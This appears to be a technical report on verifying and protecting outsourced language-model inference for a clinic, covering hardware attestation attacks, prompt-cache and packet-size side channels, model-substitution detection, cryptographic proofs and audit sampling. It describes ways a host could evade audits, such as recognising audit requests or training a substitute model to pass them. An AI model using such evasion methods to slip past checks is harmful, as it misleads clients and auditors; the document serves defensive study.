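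A third attack might carry over. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, gave the attacker and the victim separate GPUs in one server. The attacker timed its own reads from the server's memory, and these reads slowed down whenever the victim's GPU was writing there. The length of each slow period revealed the length of the victim's answer. For models that give short refusals, it also revealed whether the model had refused, with up to 95.5% accuracy (averaged over refusals and ordinary answers).

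The attack failed on about a third of new runs, and it didn't work against a typical production system that transfers data in bursts. The customers in these tests were separate processes, containers or user accounts rather than confidential virtual machines. Confidential mode would encrypt what the victim's GPU writes, but the writes would still slow the attacker's reads, so encryption alone probably wouldn't stop the leak. The host could nearly eliminate the leak by giving the two customers separate memory controllers.

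AMD's *TDXRay* summarises research in which the host traced which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX was using, in units as small as a cache line, usually 64 bytes. Such a trace can reveal a secret if the program's choice of what to read depends on it. AMD says SEV-SNP's threat model already excludes leaks of this kind, and recommends that developers write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

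### TEE.fail

Someone who can open the server can also record the data passing to and from its memory. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, demonstrated this on servers with DDR5, the memory in current machines. The researchers recorded the data with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the server.

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, as a dishonest host already does. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

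The interposer captures only encrypted data. But Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise when a value repeats at that address without being able to decrypt it.

This is enough to steal a signing key. To make a signature, the software fills a small table and then reads entries from it in an order determined by a secret number. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and recognised it when the software read it again. Each lookup in a table of 2ʷ entries reveals w bits of the secret number, so 64 lookups in a 16-entry table would reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows the secret number behind a signature can calculate the signing key, so the researchers needed to observe only one signature.

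Intel's older SGX for Pcs varied its encryption so that identical values looked different in memory. It also protected against replay, in which an attacker puts an old encrypted value back into memory. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel dropped both protections so that the server version could handle up to 1 TB. TEE.fail exploits the fact that identical values now look the same when encrypted, and other attacks exploit the lack of replay protection.

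Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel servers and extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The servers had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, so they would have passed the clinic's check of the firmware version. With this key, the researchers could use an unprotected machine to sign SGX or TDX reports containing any measurements they chose. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received the top rating.

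AMD's newest server processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent this kind of comparison. The interposer bypasses this protection by recording the data outside the processor. Chuang and colleagues used it to extract signing keys from software in an SEV-SNP virtual machine.

They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any TEE, including the user interface for a language model. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, so they didn't need to steal a key from NVIDIA. Once an attacker can forge the virtual machine's report, the client can't rely on the software meant to confirm which GPU is in use.

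### Why one stolen key affects other machines' clients

An attacker who reads one server's memory gets the data on that server. A stolen attestation key can do much wider damage, because the clinic's verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor with the right firmware.

Suppose the clinic's host is honest and guards its servers well, but the clinic's router company has stolen a key from a server in its own office. When the clinic sends a nonce, the router uses that key to sign a report containing the nonce, the approved measurements and a hash of the router's own public key. It also forwards a genuine report from a GPU. Every check passes, and the clinic encrypts the patient's note to the router. The host can't prevent this, because the attack never touches its machines.

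If a verifier accepts keys from N machines, and each key has an independent chance q of having been stolen, then

chance that someone can forge a report = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose q, the chance that a given machine's attestation key has been extracted, is 1 in 100,000 and independent across machines. The chance that at least one accepted machine's key has been extracted is then about 63% for a verifier that accepts 100,000 machines and 0.01% for one that accepts ten. The true chance may be much higher for the verifier that accepts 100,000, because an attacker can buy a server of an accepted type and extract its key.

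The damage also spreads when many machines share a key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine in Secret, a blockchain network that keeps users' data confidential, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

### Other attacks on the memory connection

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from shortly before TEE.fail, work on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap as an earlier version of the TEE.fail method, which also matches encrypted values against a list of known ones.

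The Battering RAM attack uses a device that can later redirect protected addresses, changing what the processor reads. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old data (The Hacker News, *$50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel*, 2025). The attack works on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that DDR5 servers are also vulnerable to attacks that exploit the lack of replay protection. Their interposer makes the memory ignore new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't reveal this because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used the interposer to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The device costs under $200 and runs at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier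 DDR5 interposers that had to slow the memory down. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited and that a simple software fix isn't possible.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel said TEE.fail doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

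This is reasonable if the client is worried about a remote administrator or an intruder who breaks into the host's systems over the internet, because neither can attach anything to a memory module.

Relying on the host for physical security is much less reasonable if the client wants protection from the host itself. The host has physical access to the servers and controls the operating system, and TEE.fail requires both. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers design server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, while many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

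Physical attacks that read memory are hard to scale, because a dishonest host would have to open its servers one at a time, and the more employees it involved, the more likely one would be to talk. This is the best argument for the vendors, but it is a weak argument about stealing attestation keys, since one tampered server can supply a key that works against clients everywhere. The attacker also may not need the host's approval. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, names data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes, and says the attack leaves no trace.

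If the hospital that runs a closed model in its own building used a vulnerable Intel server, the server's administrator could extract the attestation key, forge a report and receive the model's key from the provider's broker. The administrator could then take the weights without breaking into the protected loader.

### Tampering before delivery

Someone who handles the server before it reaches the data centre could add an interposer or change the firmware. Inspecting the server as it starts might not reveal the interposer, because the Battering RAM interposer can behave normally until the attacker switches it on.

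Shen and Qin warn of a similar risk from the flaw they used on Milan. An attacker could put code in the secure processor, and the server would still start normally. Milan customers who don't use SEV-SNP are at risk, as are owners of some Threadripper PRO workstations with the same flaw. Neither group has an attestation report that might reveal the old firmware. They can remove the code by reinstalling official firmware.

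### Countermeasures

Hosts can't install a better memory encryption system on existing processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't provide one, so clients have to limit the damage from attacks in other ways.

| Measure | Protection against a key stolen from another server | Protection against tampering with the client's own server | Who has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
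| Guarded data centre | None | Keeps outsiders away and makes tampering harder for a lone employee | The data centre's operator |
| List of approved processors | Verifier rejects the key | None for a processor already on the list | Whoever keeps the list |
| Proof of location | Verifier rejects the key, unless it came from an approved site | None against the site's operator | Whoever vouches for the site |
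| Keys from two vendors | Attacker also needs the second vendor's key or genuine evidence to borrow | None if the attacker reads the memory directly | At least one of the vendors |

A list of approved processors would probably help the clinic most. It would stop the router company from using a key from a server in its office. Apple's ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet could serve the same purpose. The list has to come from someone other than the host, or the host could add any processor it liked.

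Proof of location works less directly. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about assuring clients that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or processor lists. Such a check would help most if the clinic's host rented its servers from a large cloud company, because the host's staff couldn't touch the machines and the cloud company could vouch for their location. The clinic would then depend on the cloud company, which controls both the building and the hypervisor, instead of on a small host it knows little about.

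Apple's rule requiring keys from two independent vendors protects against a single stolen key only if the two attestation reports are linked. TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's check with a genuine report from another computer. The link therefore has to depend on something the attacker can't forge with the stolen key.

### Packet sizes and shared caches

Some attackers don't need to break the hardware at all. Many services send an answer one token at a time so that users can start reading early. Encryption hides each token's text but not the size of the packet that carries it. If each packet contains one token,

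packet size = c + length of the token

where c is the same for every packet. Suppose the model wrote "Stop the warfarin today" and split it into "Stop", " the", " war", "farin" and " today". Someone watching the network would learn that the tokens were 4, 4, 4, 5 and 6 characters long, and could look for likely sentences with that pattern. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which attackers read encrypted responses this way.

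A confidential virtual machine doesn't prevent this leak, because the packets have to leave the machine, and the host and the router can both watch them. They therefore regain some of the information that attestation had denied them. The clinic can avoid most of the leak by requesting each answer in one piece, and it loses little by doing so when the answer is a referral letter. An observer would still learn the letter's approximate length unless the software added padding.

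Another customer can learn about prompts from how quickly the service starts to answer, because serving software reuses stored results when two prompts start the same way. Roughly,

time to first token = a + b(n − m)

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, m is the number whose results the software can reuse, and a and b depend on the machine. If the software shares these results between customers, an attacker can send a guess at how the clinic's prompt begins. A fast response suggests that the guess was right.

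The attacker can also guess a prompt one part at a time. If the clinic's prompts contained three fields with 100 possible values each, guessing all three at once could take a million attempts, while guessing them in order would take at most 300. The attacker would need to know the text before the fields and be able to tell the timing of a correct guess from that of a wrong one.

All the attestation checks would still pass, because the approved software would be working as its developers intended. The host can prevent the leak by keeping each customer's stored results separate, and someone reviewing the software for the clinic should check that it does. The clinic can also protect itself by starting every prompt with the same long, secret random string. Its own requests can still reuse stored results, but another customer can't guess the string.

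## Checking which model was served without trusted hardware

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary server look like an approved one, and many hosts don't offer attestation. The clinic can also test its host by examining the answers, without trusting a chip maker.

Zhou and colleagues define an honest service as one that keeps its answers within the agreed tolerance ε of the contracted model's and bills correctly. The answers include any hidden reasoning, so a host that pads the reasoning with useless tokens isn't honest even if it counts them correctly.

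A host can also swap the model for only some requests, which is harder to detect. If it answers a share q of requests with a cheaper model M′, then its answers follow

S(x) = (1 − q)M(x) + qM′(x)

and, under a common distance measure called total variation,

D(S(x), M(x)) = q × D(M′(x), M(x))

Swapping the model on one request in ten therefore produces a difference only a tenth as large as swapping it on every request. If the tolerance ε is loose enough, a provider that does this would count as honest.

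### Why two honest runs differ

The clinic's model is open, so the clinic could run its own copy, but comparing the answers word for word would wrongly flag honest hosts. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each sum rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order inside a GPU depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests are in the batch.

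These differences are tiny, but sometimes two candidates for the next token have almost the same score, and rounding decides between them. The rest of the answer then follows from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same input with random sampling turned off.

Special software can make every run identical if the model, the serving software and the chip stay the same. A client rarely has the same setup as its host, so a practical check has to allow for harmless differences.

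### Comparing many answers

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin devised, compares a host's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the weights. The client collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and calculates

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the host, b and b′ are reference answers, and E is an average. The function k measures how alike two answers are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as alike as answers within a set, and the result is close to zero. The client can learn how much variation to expect by comparing two sets of reference answers.

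According to Zhou and colleagues, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against a range of changes to the model, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In mid-2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used the test on 31 endpoints (one model at one company) across nine companies that hosted Llama models. At 11 of them, the distribution of answers differed from that produced by Meta's published weights.

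That audit is too old to be strong evidence about the same companies now. More recent counts, such as Wu and colleagues' finding that 9 of 20 routers deviated, come mostly from resellers and small routers, so it's unclear how often established hosts deviate today.

A newer test is designed to avoid flagging hosts that merely use different settings, such as penalties for repeating words. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for answers that remain unusual for the advertised model across temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. The client counts these answers and compares the count with a threshold it calibrated on its own copy of the model under many legitimate settings.

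The researchers tested the method on 26 honest endpoints and on seven that served substitute models. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This is a large improvement over tests that allowed for the same range of honest settings, which had no power to detect such a mixture with 200 requests.

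After finding a deviation, a client can try to identify its cause. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the answers received with the typical answers of several candidate models and picks the candidate that best explains them. It also estimates what share of requests the substitute handled.

The client of a closed model has no reference weights, so it can only compare the service's answers with earlier ones. This would reveal a change, but not a provider that was dishonest from the start. Statistical comparison also can't check the number of tokens billed. For hidden reasoning, Zhou and colleagues describe CoIn, a system in which the provider builds a tree of hashes over the reasoning tokens so that the client can check their number. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cheating in tests, but it needs the provider's cooperation and can't confirm that the contracted model wrote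 those tokens.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A cooperative host can supply much better evidence than text alone. As a model processes each token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. In the TOPLOC system, the host records the 128 largest activations in the final layer, with their positions, and sends them to the checker in compressed form.

The checker needs its own copy of the model's weights. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the activations with the host's fingerprint, allowing for small numerical differences. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer. Fingerprints of this kind add about 5 to 20 bytes per token.

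Zhou and colleagues say that TOPLOC detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, but Karvonen and colleagues say that it misses small changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. This seems to be because TOPLOC uses one threshold for every model. When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated a threshold for each case, TOPLOC's fingerprints revealed 4-bit quantisation within a few tokens.

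Karvonen and colleagues also propose an alternative fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The host and the checker each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between them. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. In one of the harder tests, where the host and checker used different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

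Neither fingerprint shows that the real model wrote the answer. A host could write the text with a cheap model, run the real model over it once and send genuine fingerprints. This could still save the host money. Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the real model removes the reason to cheat, but they also estimate that reading a text costs only a fifth to a third as much as writing it. If the cheap model cost a tenth as much as the real one, the host would pay 30 to 43% of what it costs to write the answer with the real model, and would pass every check.

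### Replaying an answer with the same seed

The checker can close this gap by also checking how the host chose each word. A model gives every possible next token a score ℓᵢ. Many serving programs then add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and pick the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone with the same starting value, or seed, gets the same noise. In Token-DiFR, the checker runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and answer, adds the noise and calculates how far the host's token t falls short of the best one:

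δ = max(zᵢ) − z_t

Suppose the next word in a letter could be "daily", "weekly" or "monthly", with scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the seed gives noise of 0.45, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 5.45, 5.5 and 1.3, so the host should return "weekly". If it returned another word, δ would be the gap between that word's total and 5.5. Rounding could explain the gap of 0.05 for "daily", but not the gap of 4.2 for "monthly". The checker caps very large values of δ and averages over many tokens.

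Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of an honest host's tokens matched the checker's exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model usually produces the same token as the original.

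The results were worse when the host and checker used different GPUs. For the largest model, the standard version of the test could distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 only when the GPUs matched.

The seed also makes cheating harder to disguise. Some simpler tests check only how likely the host's words are under the real model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a test by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until its words were, on average, as likely as the real model's. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution, because the seed leaves the host almost no choice of words.

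Honest hosts also have reasons to want such a check. Anthropic once went weeks without noticing a bug that kept its service from choosing the most likely words. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the host, but the host has to accept the client's seed and use a known sampling method. At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, so the client doesn't need a seed. The clinic could therefore start today, without asking its host, by setting the temperature to zero and replaying some answers on a machine it trusts. This wouldn't help the client of a closed model. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such a client never has the weights and may not know the seed or the instructions that the provider added to the prompt.

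### Proving an answer cryptographically

A client can check a cryptographic proof without having a copy of the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. With each answer, the host sends a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose a host claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. A client can choose a random vector r and test whether

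A(Br) = Cr

To check a claimed product C = AB of two n × n matrices, a verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB the ordinary way takes n³. If C is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail when the entries of r are drawn from a large set of numbers. Proof systems for language models apply related tests to every step and use commitments in place of the matrices. The host has to commit to its intermediate results before it learns the random values, so it can't tailor false results to pass.

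These tests usually require integers, so most systems prove the result of an integer version of the model. This avoids disputes over rounding, but the host must then serve the integer version, whose answers differ from the original's.

In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to handle a fairly large language model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, proving one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 803 seconds, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. They cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token.

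Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026, and Solberg (2026) described another in *Sable* the same month. Song's FlashProve-Next instead proves only random samples of the calculation.

| System and tested model | What one proof covers | Cost of proving | Proof size and time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | One pass through the model | 803 seconds | Not comparable: measured on a smaller model | Yes |
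| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | Up to 1,024 tokens; by default, only one generated token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of inference | 18.8 MB; 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | A whole reply; tested with up to 16,384 tokens | 41 to 50 times the time of inference | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens; 19 seconds on one CPU core | No |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B | Limits on the share of work and tokens that can be wrong | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB; about 10 milliseconds | Meant to, but the proof of this is incomplete for the tested version |

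FlashProve's figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The overhead figure compares FlashProve with a popular serving program reading the same text as a prompt. Reading text is faster than generating it, so the overhead would probably be lower compared with generating an answer. The article also reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

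FlashProve's default check covers only the last token in the window. An optional check covers every token but applies a looser standard. Solberg notes that neither check verifies random sampling, and that a truncated reply will pass as a complete one. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

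A host can't serve the ordinary model and expect to prove its answers exactly, because its outputs differ from those of FlashProve's integer model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every position. This is unsurprising, since the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 times (0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009).

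Sable suits the clinic better. It covers the whole reply, including where the model stops, and it can check random sampling with a seed the client helps set. Its proofs would gradually leak a closed model's weights, but the clinic's model is open. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving takes 92.5 seconds, so the clinic would have to wait for the proof or check it after using the answer.

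The integer version that Sable proves is a little less accurate than the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, its top-ranked next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, it scores within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A clinic that wanted proofs would have to accept this version in its contract.

FlashProve-Next avoids the integer version. The host serves the model normally, commits to a record of its calculations, and then proves that randomly chosen parts of the record are correct to within rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the proof samples k parts, the chance of escaping detection in one attempt is at most

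(1 − σ)ᵏ

When σ is one half and k is 105, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheating host could try again with slightly different records, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give it less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

The proof's main drawback is that, at the default settings, a host could skip almost half the work or replace almost half the tokens and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 691 samples for every 105 used by default, which makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the system to catch hosts that save money on a large scale, and accepts that it may miss small changes to the text. It therefore wouldn't protect the clinic from a host that altered one dose in a letter. The paper is also a very recent preprint by a single author, so its security claims need more scrutiny.

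Researchers have also tried proofs that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the host commits to its activations and reveals those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. The guarantee assumes that different models have distinguishable activations, and a clever host might find a way around that assumption.

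### Encrypted inference and its cost

None of these checks hides the clinic's notes from the host. Keeping the notes secret without trusted hardware requires encrypted inference. With homomorphic encryption, the host calculates on data it can't read. With secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate together without any of them seeing the data.

Both remain far too slow for the clinic. Zhou and colleagues found that only two of the eight protocols they surveyed had run on a model with at least 7 billion parameters. At PUMA's speed of about five minutes per token, a 500-token letter would take nearly 42 hours.

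A cheaper alternative hides the data behind random numbers. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, split the work between a confidential virtual machine, which handles the plain text, and an ordinary GPU, which holds the weights W. The virtual machine adds a random mask M to its data E before sending it to the GPU, then removes the mask's effect from the result:

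(E + M)W − MW = EW

The virtual machine calculates MW without knowing the weights by having the GPU multiply a set of public random rows by W in advance, then later combining the results in secret proportions. Known attacks then recovered 1.34% of tokens, down from over 97.5%.

The mask may hide less than this suggests. Because there are fewer public rows than columns, the cloud company can find a matrix N that turns every mask into zero. Multiplying the masked data by N gives EN, which is part of the original data, unmasked. The design also assumes that the cloud company follows the protocol, and the client still needs attestation for the virtual machine.

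Keeping requests secret from the host may reduce the computation needed for verification. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a method for private inference can also be used to verify it. Secrecy also helps with audits, because a host that can't read requests has trouble telling a test from a real one. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) also combine privacy and verification in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, which presents a protocol for open models like the clinic's.

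### How many answers to audit

Replaying or proving every answer would be expensive, so the clinic might check a random sample. Suppose the host uses a cheaper model for a share q of requests, the clinic audits a share a, and each audit of a swapped answer detects the swap with probability d. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n requests is

1 − (1 − qad)ⁿ

If the host swaps one request in ten (q = 0.1), the clinic audits one in a hundred (a = 0.01), and an audit detects a swap 80% of the time (d = 0.8), the clinic has about a 98% chance of catching the host at least once over 5,000 requests. It would audit about 50 requests, of which about five would have swapped answers. If the host swapped only one request in a hundred, the chance of catching it would fall to about 33%.

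Replaying a letter of several hundred tokens could plausibly detect a large change by the host 80% of the time. The detection rate would be lower than that for a one-word answer or for a statistical comparison of single answers.

The clinic also has to allow for false alarms. If each audit wrongly flagged an honest answer 1% of the time, 50 audits of an honest host would produce at least one alarm about 39% of the time. After an alarm, the clinic should replay more answers before accusing anyone.

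The formula fails if the host can recognise audits. If it spots a share r of them and answers those honestly, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − qad(1 − r))ⁿ

A host that recognised 95% of audits would reduce the clinic's chance of catching it from 98% to 18%, and one that recognised all of them would never get caught. Audits can be easy to recognise. Model equality testing involves sending the same prompt several times, which a clinic would rarely do in normal use. Benchmark questions and requests from a new account would also stand out.

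The clinic can prevent this by choosing what to audit after the answers arrive, so that the host has to decide whether to cheat before the clinic has chosen. The clinic would send every request at a temperature of zero, keep the prompts and answers, and later replay a random 1%. The host could still cheat customers who never check, but that wouldn't affect the clinic. The clinic would have to run the replay on a machine it trusts with patient notes, or the audit would expose them.

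The same approach would reduce the computation needed for cryptographic proofs. If proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as generating it, proving a random 1% of answers would add about 40% to 50% to the computation needed for inference. The client would again have to choose which answers to check after receiving them.

A host can also train its substitute model to pass an audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after extra training, passed audits that identify a model by its answers to set questions. Such training would be much less effective against a replay of ordinary answers, because the substitute would have to choose the same token as the real model almost every time. A host could still use a small model for requests so easy that both models give the same answer, but those swaps would do the clinic little harm.

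### What clients can adopt without the host

| Method | What the checker needs | Does the host have to cooperate? | Extra cost | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Reference weights and many answers | No | Repeated requests and reference answers | Rare substitutions and the bill |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights, prompt, answer and fingerprints | Yes | A few bytes per token and one pass through the model | Whether the model wrote the text |
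| Replay with a shared seed | Weights, prompt, answer and seed | Only to accept the seed, and not at a temperature of zero | One pass through the model | Very small changes, if the equipment differs |
| Cryptographic proof | Commitment, prompt, answer and proof | Yes | Roughly 40 to 95 times inference for exact proofs | Anything outside the proved statement, such as sampling in FlashProve |
| Remote attestation | Signed evidence, reference values and the chip makers' certificates | Yes | From under 1% to over a third of throughput | Broken hardware, bugs in approved software, and the weights if nothing hashes them |

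Attestation is the only method in the table that also hides the prompt from the host, and it takes far less computation than an exact proof. A proof is better evidence of which model answered, because someone with a stolen chip key can't forge it. Neither a proof nor a hash of the weights can rule out a backdoor.

Zhou and colleagues' survey covers 20 defences against a dishonest provider or host. Ten use cryptography or protected hardware, and customers can't adopt any of these alone. Customers can use six of the other ten without help. One of the six is model equality testing, and the other five alter the prompt or keep part of the work on the customer's machine. For open models, customers can also use replay at a temperature of zero, which the survey doesn't include.

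The clinic could replace patients' names and addresses with placeholders before sending a note, and restore them in the reply. The rest of the note would still be readable, and a rare disease, an occupation and the date of an operation might still identify the patient. Removing those details could make the letter useless.

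## Handling failed requests and failed checks under each trust assumption

The clinic can encrypt its prompts, check its host's attestation evidence and replay a sample of the answers, but one of these steps will eventually fail. Its program then has to handle the failure, usually within seconds and before anyone knows the cause.

A request may time out, an answer may arrive malformed, or a tool request may make no sense. The host's evidence may fail a check, or the verifier may be unreachable, which leaves the clinic with no verdict. Accidents and attacks can look identical from the clinic's server, so the right response depends on what the clinic assumes about the host. A program fails closed if it refuses to proceed after a failed check, and fails open if it proceeds without the protection.

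### An honest host that breaks down

If the clinic trusts its host to be honest, it can treat every failure as a crash. Its program resends the request with exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failed attempt (for example one second, then two, then four) to give an overloaded host time to recover. A small random delay keeps thousands of clients from retrying at the same moment. If retries don't help, the program switches to another host, a step called failover.

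Many routers retry failed calls and switch providers automatically. Bifrost's *Retries & Fallbacks* describes a router that retries at one company with exponential backoff and moves to a different company once the retries run out. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* gives an example with a ten-second limit on each call, three retries per model and one backup model. If all eight calls hung, the clinic would wait at least 80 seconds for an error message. If the clinic's own program also tried four times, one request could turn into 32 calls. LiteLLM warns that a client never gets the backup's answer if it gives up too early.

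After a timeout, the clinic can't tell whether the work was done. Asking for a letter twice only costs money, but repeating an action could book a patient twice. To make actions safe to repeat, the clinic's program can give each one an identifier, and the appointment system can ignore a second request with the same identifier. The program should derive the identifier from the task, such as the follow-up to a particular visit. If it used the model's answer instead, a second run might produce 10:30 rather than 10:00, and the identifiers would differ, so the patient would get two appointments.

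The connection may also break in the middle of an answer. The safest course is to discard the partial text and start again, because a second host won't continue the answer in the same words the first would have used. Wang and Tian's gateway never switches hosts once an answer has begun.

### A curious host

A curious host doesn't fake timeouts, but a request that timed out may already have delivered the note. If the clinic then sends the note to another host, two companies may have it. Retrying at the same host doesn't expose the note to another company, so the clinic should retry there for longer than it would with an honest host before switching.

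Suppose each host is down 2% of the time and has a 2% chance of being dishonest, and all these risks are independent. With n hosts, the chance that all are down is 0.02ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Hosts (hypothetical) | All down at once | Downtime per year | At least one dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 175 hours | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 3.5 hours | 4.0% |
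| 3 | 0.0008% | 4 minutes | 5.9% |

Adding a second host cuts downtime by about 172 hours a year, and adding a third cuts it by less than four more, but each adds about two percentage points of risk. A clinic that can write its own letters for a few hours a year should probably use only two hosts.

The risk also depends on how the clinic uses its hosts. If each note goes to only one of the three, the expected share of notes that reach a dishonest host is still 2%. Splitting the notes among more hosts makes at least one leak more likely but each leak smaller. If every note goes to all three, each note has a 5.9% chance of reaching a dishonest host.

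A router may spread requests among hosts even when nothing has failed. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service by default picks hosts at random, favouring those with good prices, speed and reliability. It also keeps sending a small share of requests to much worse hosts in case they improve. If the clinic sent 1,000 separate requests a day, a host with 1% of the traffic would see about ten. A host that wanted to collect prompts could attract more by cutting its price, since none of these criteria covers how a host handles prompts. The clinic can prevent this by giving the router a list of permitted hosts.

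Refusals need more careful handling than crashes. If one company rejects a request for violating its content policy, LiteLLM can forward the request to another. Notes about overdoses or sexual abuse are probably the most likely to trigger such a filter, so the clinic's most sensitive notes could be sent to more companies than its other notes.

### A malicious host or router

A malicious party can cause the failures that the clinic's program reacts to. A router company can steer the clinic's notes to a host it controls by dropping requests to other hosts and reporting timeouts. Automatic health checks can make this steering easier. In LiteLLM's example, a host that fails more than three calls within 30 seconds gets no traffic for the next 30 seconds. An attacker on the network who could block four calls at a time could keep an honest host out of use.

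Under Wang and Tian's contract, an attacker who delays traffic can trigger a switch that the contract permits, but can't make the router use a host that the contract doesn't list. Every backup therefore has to meet the same requirements as the first choice. If the clinic lists an ordinary host as a last resort, an attacker can force the clinic to use it by delaying traffic.

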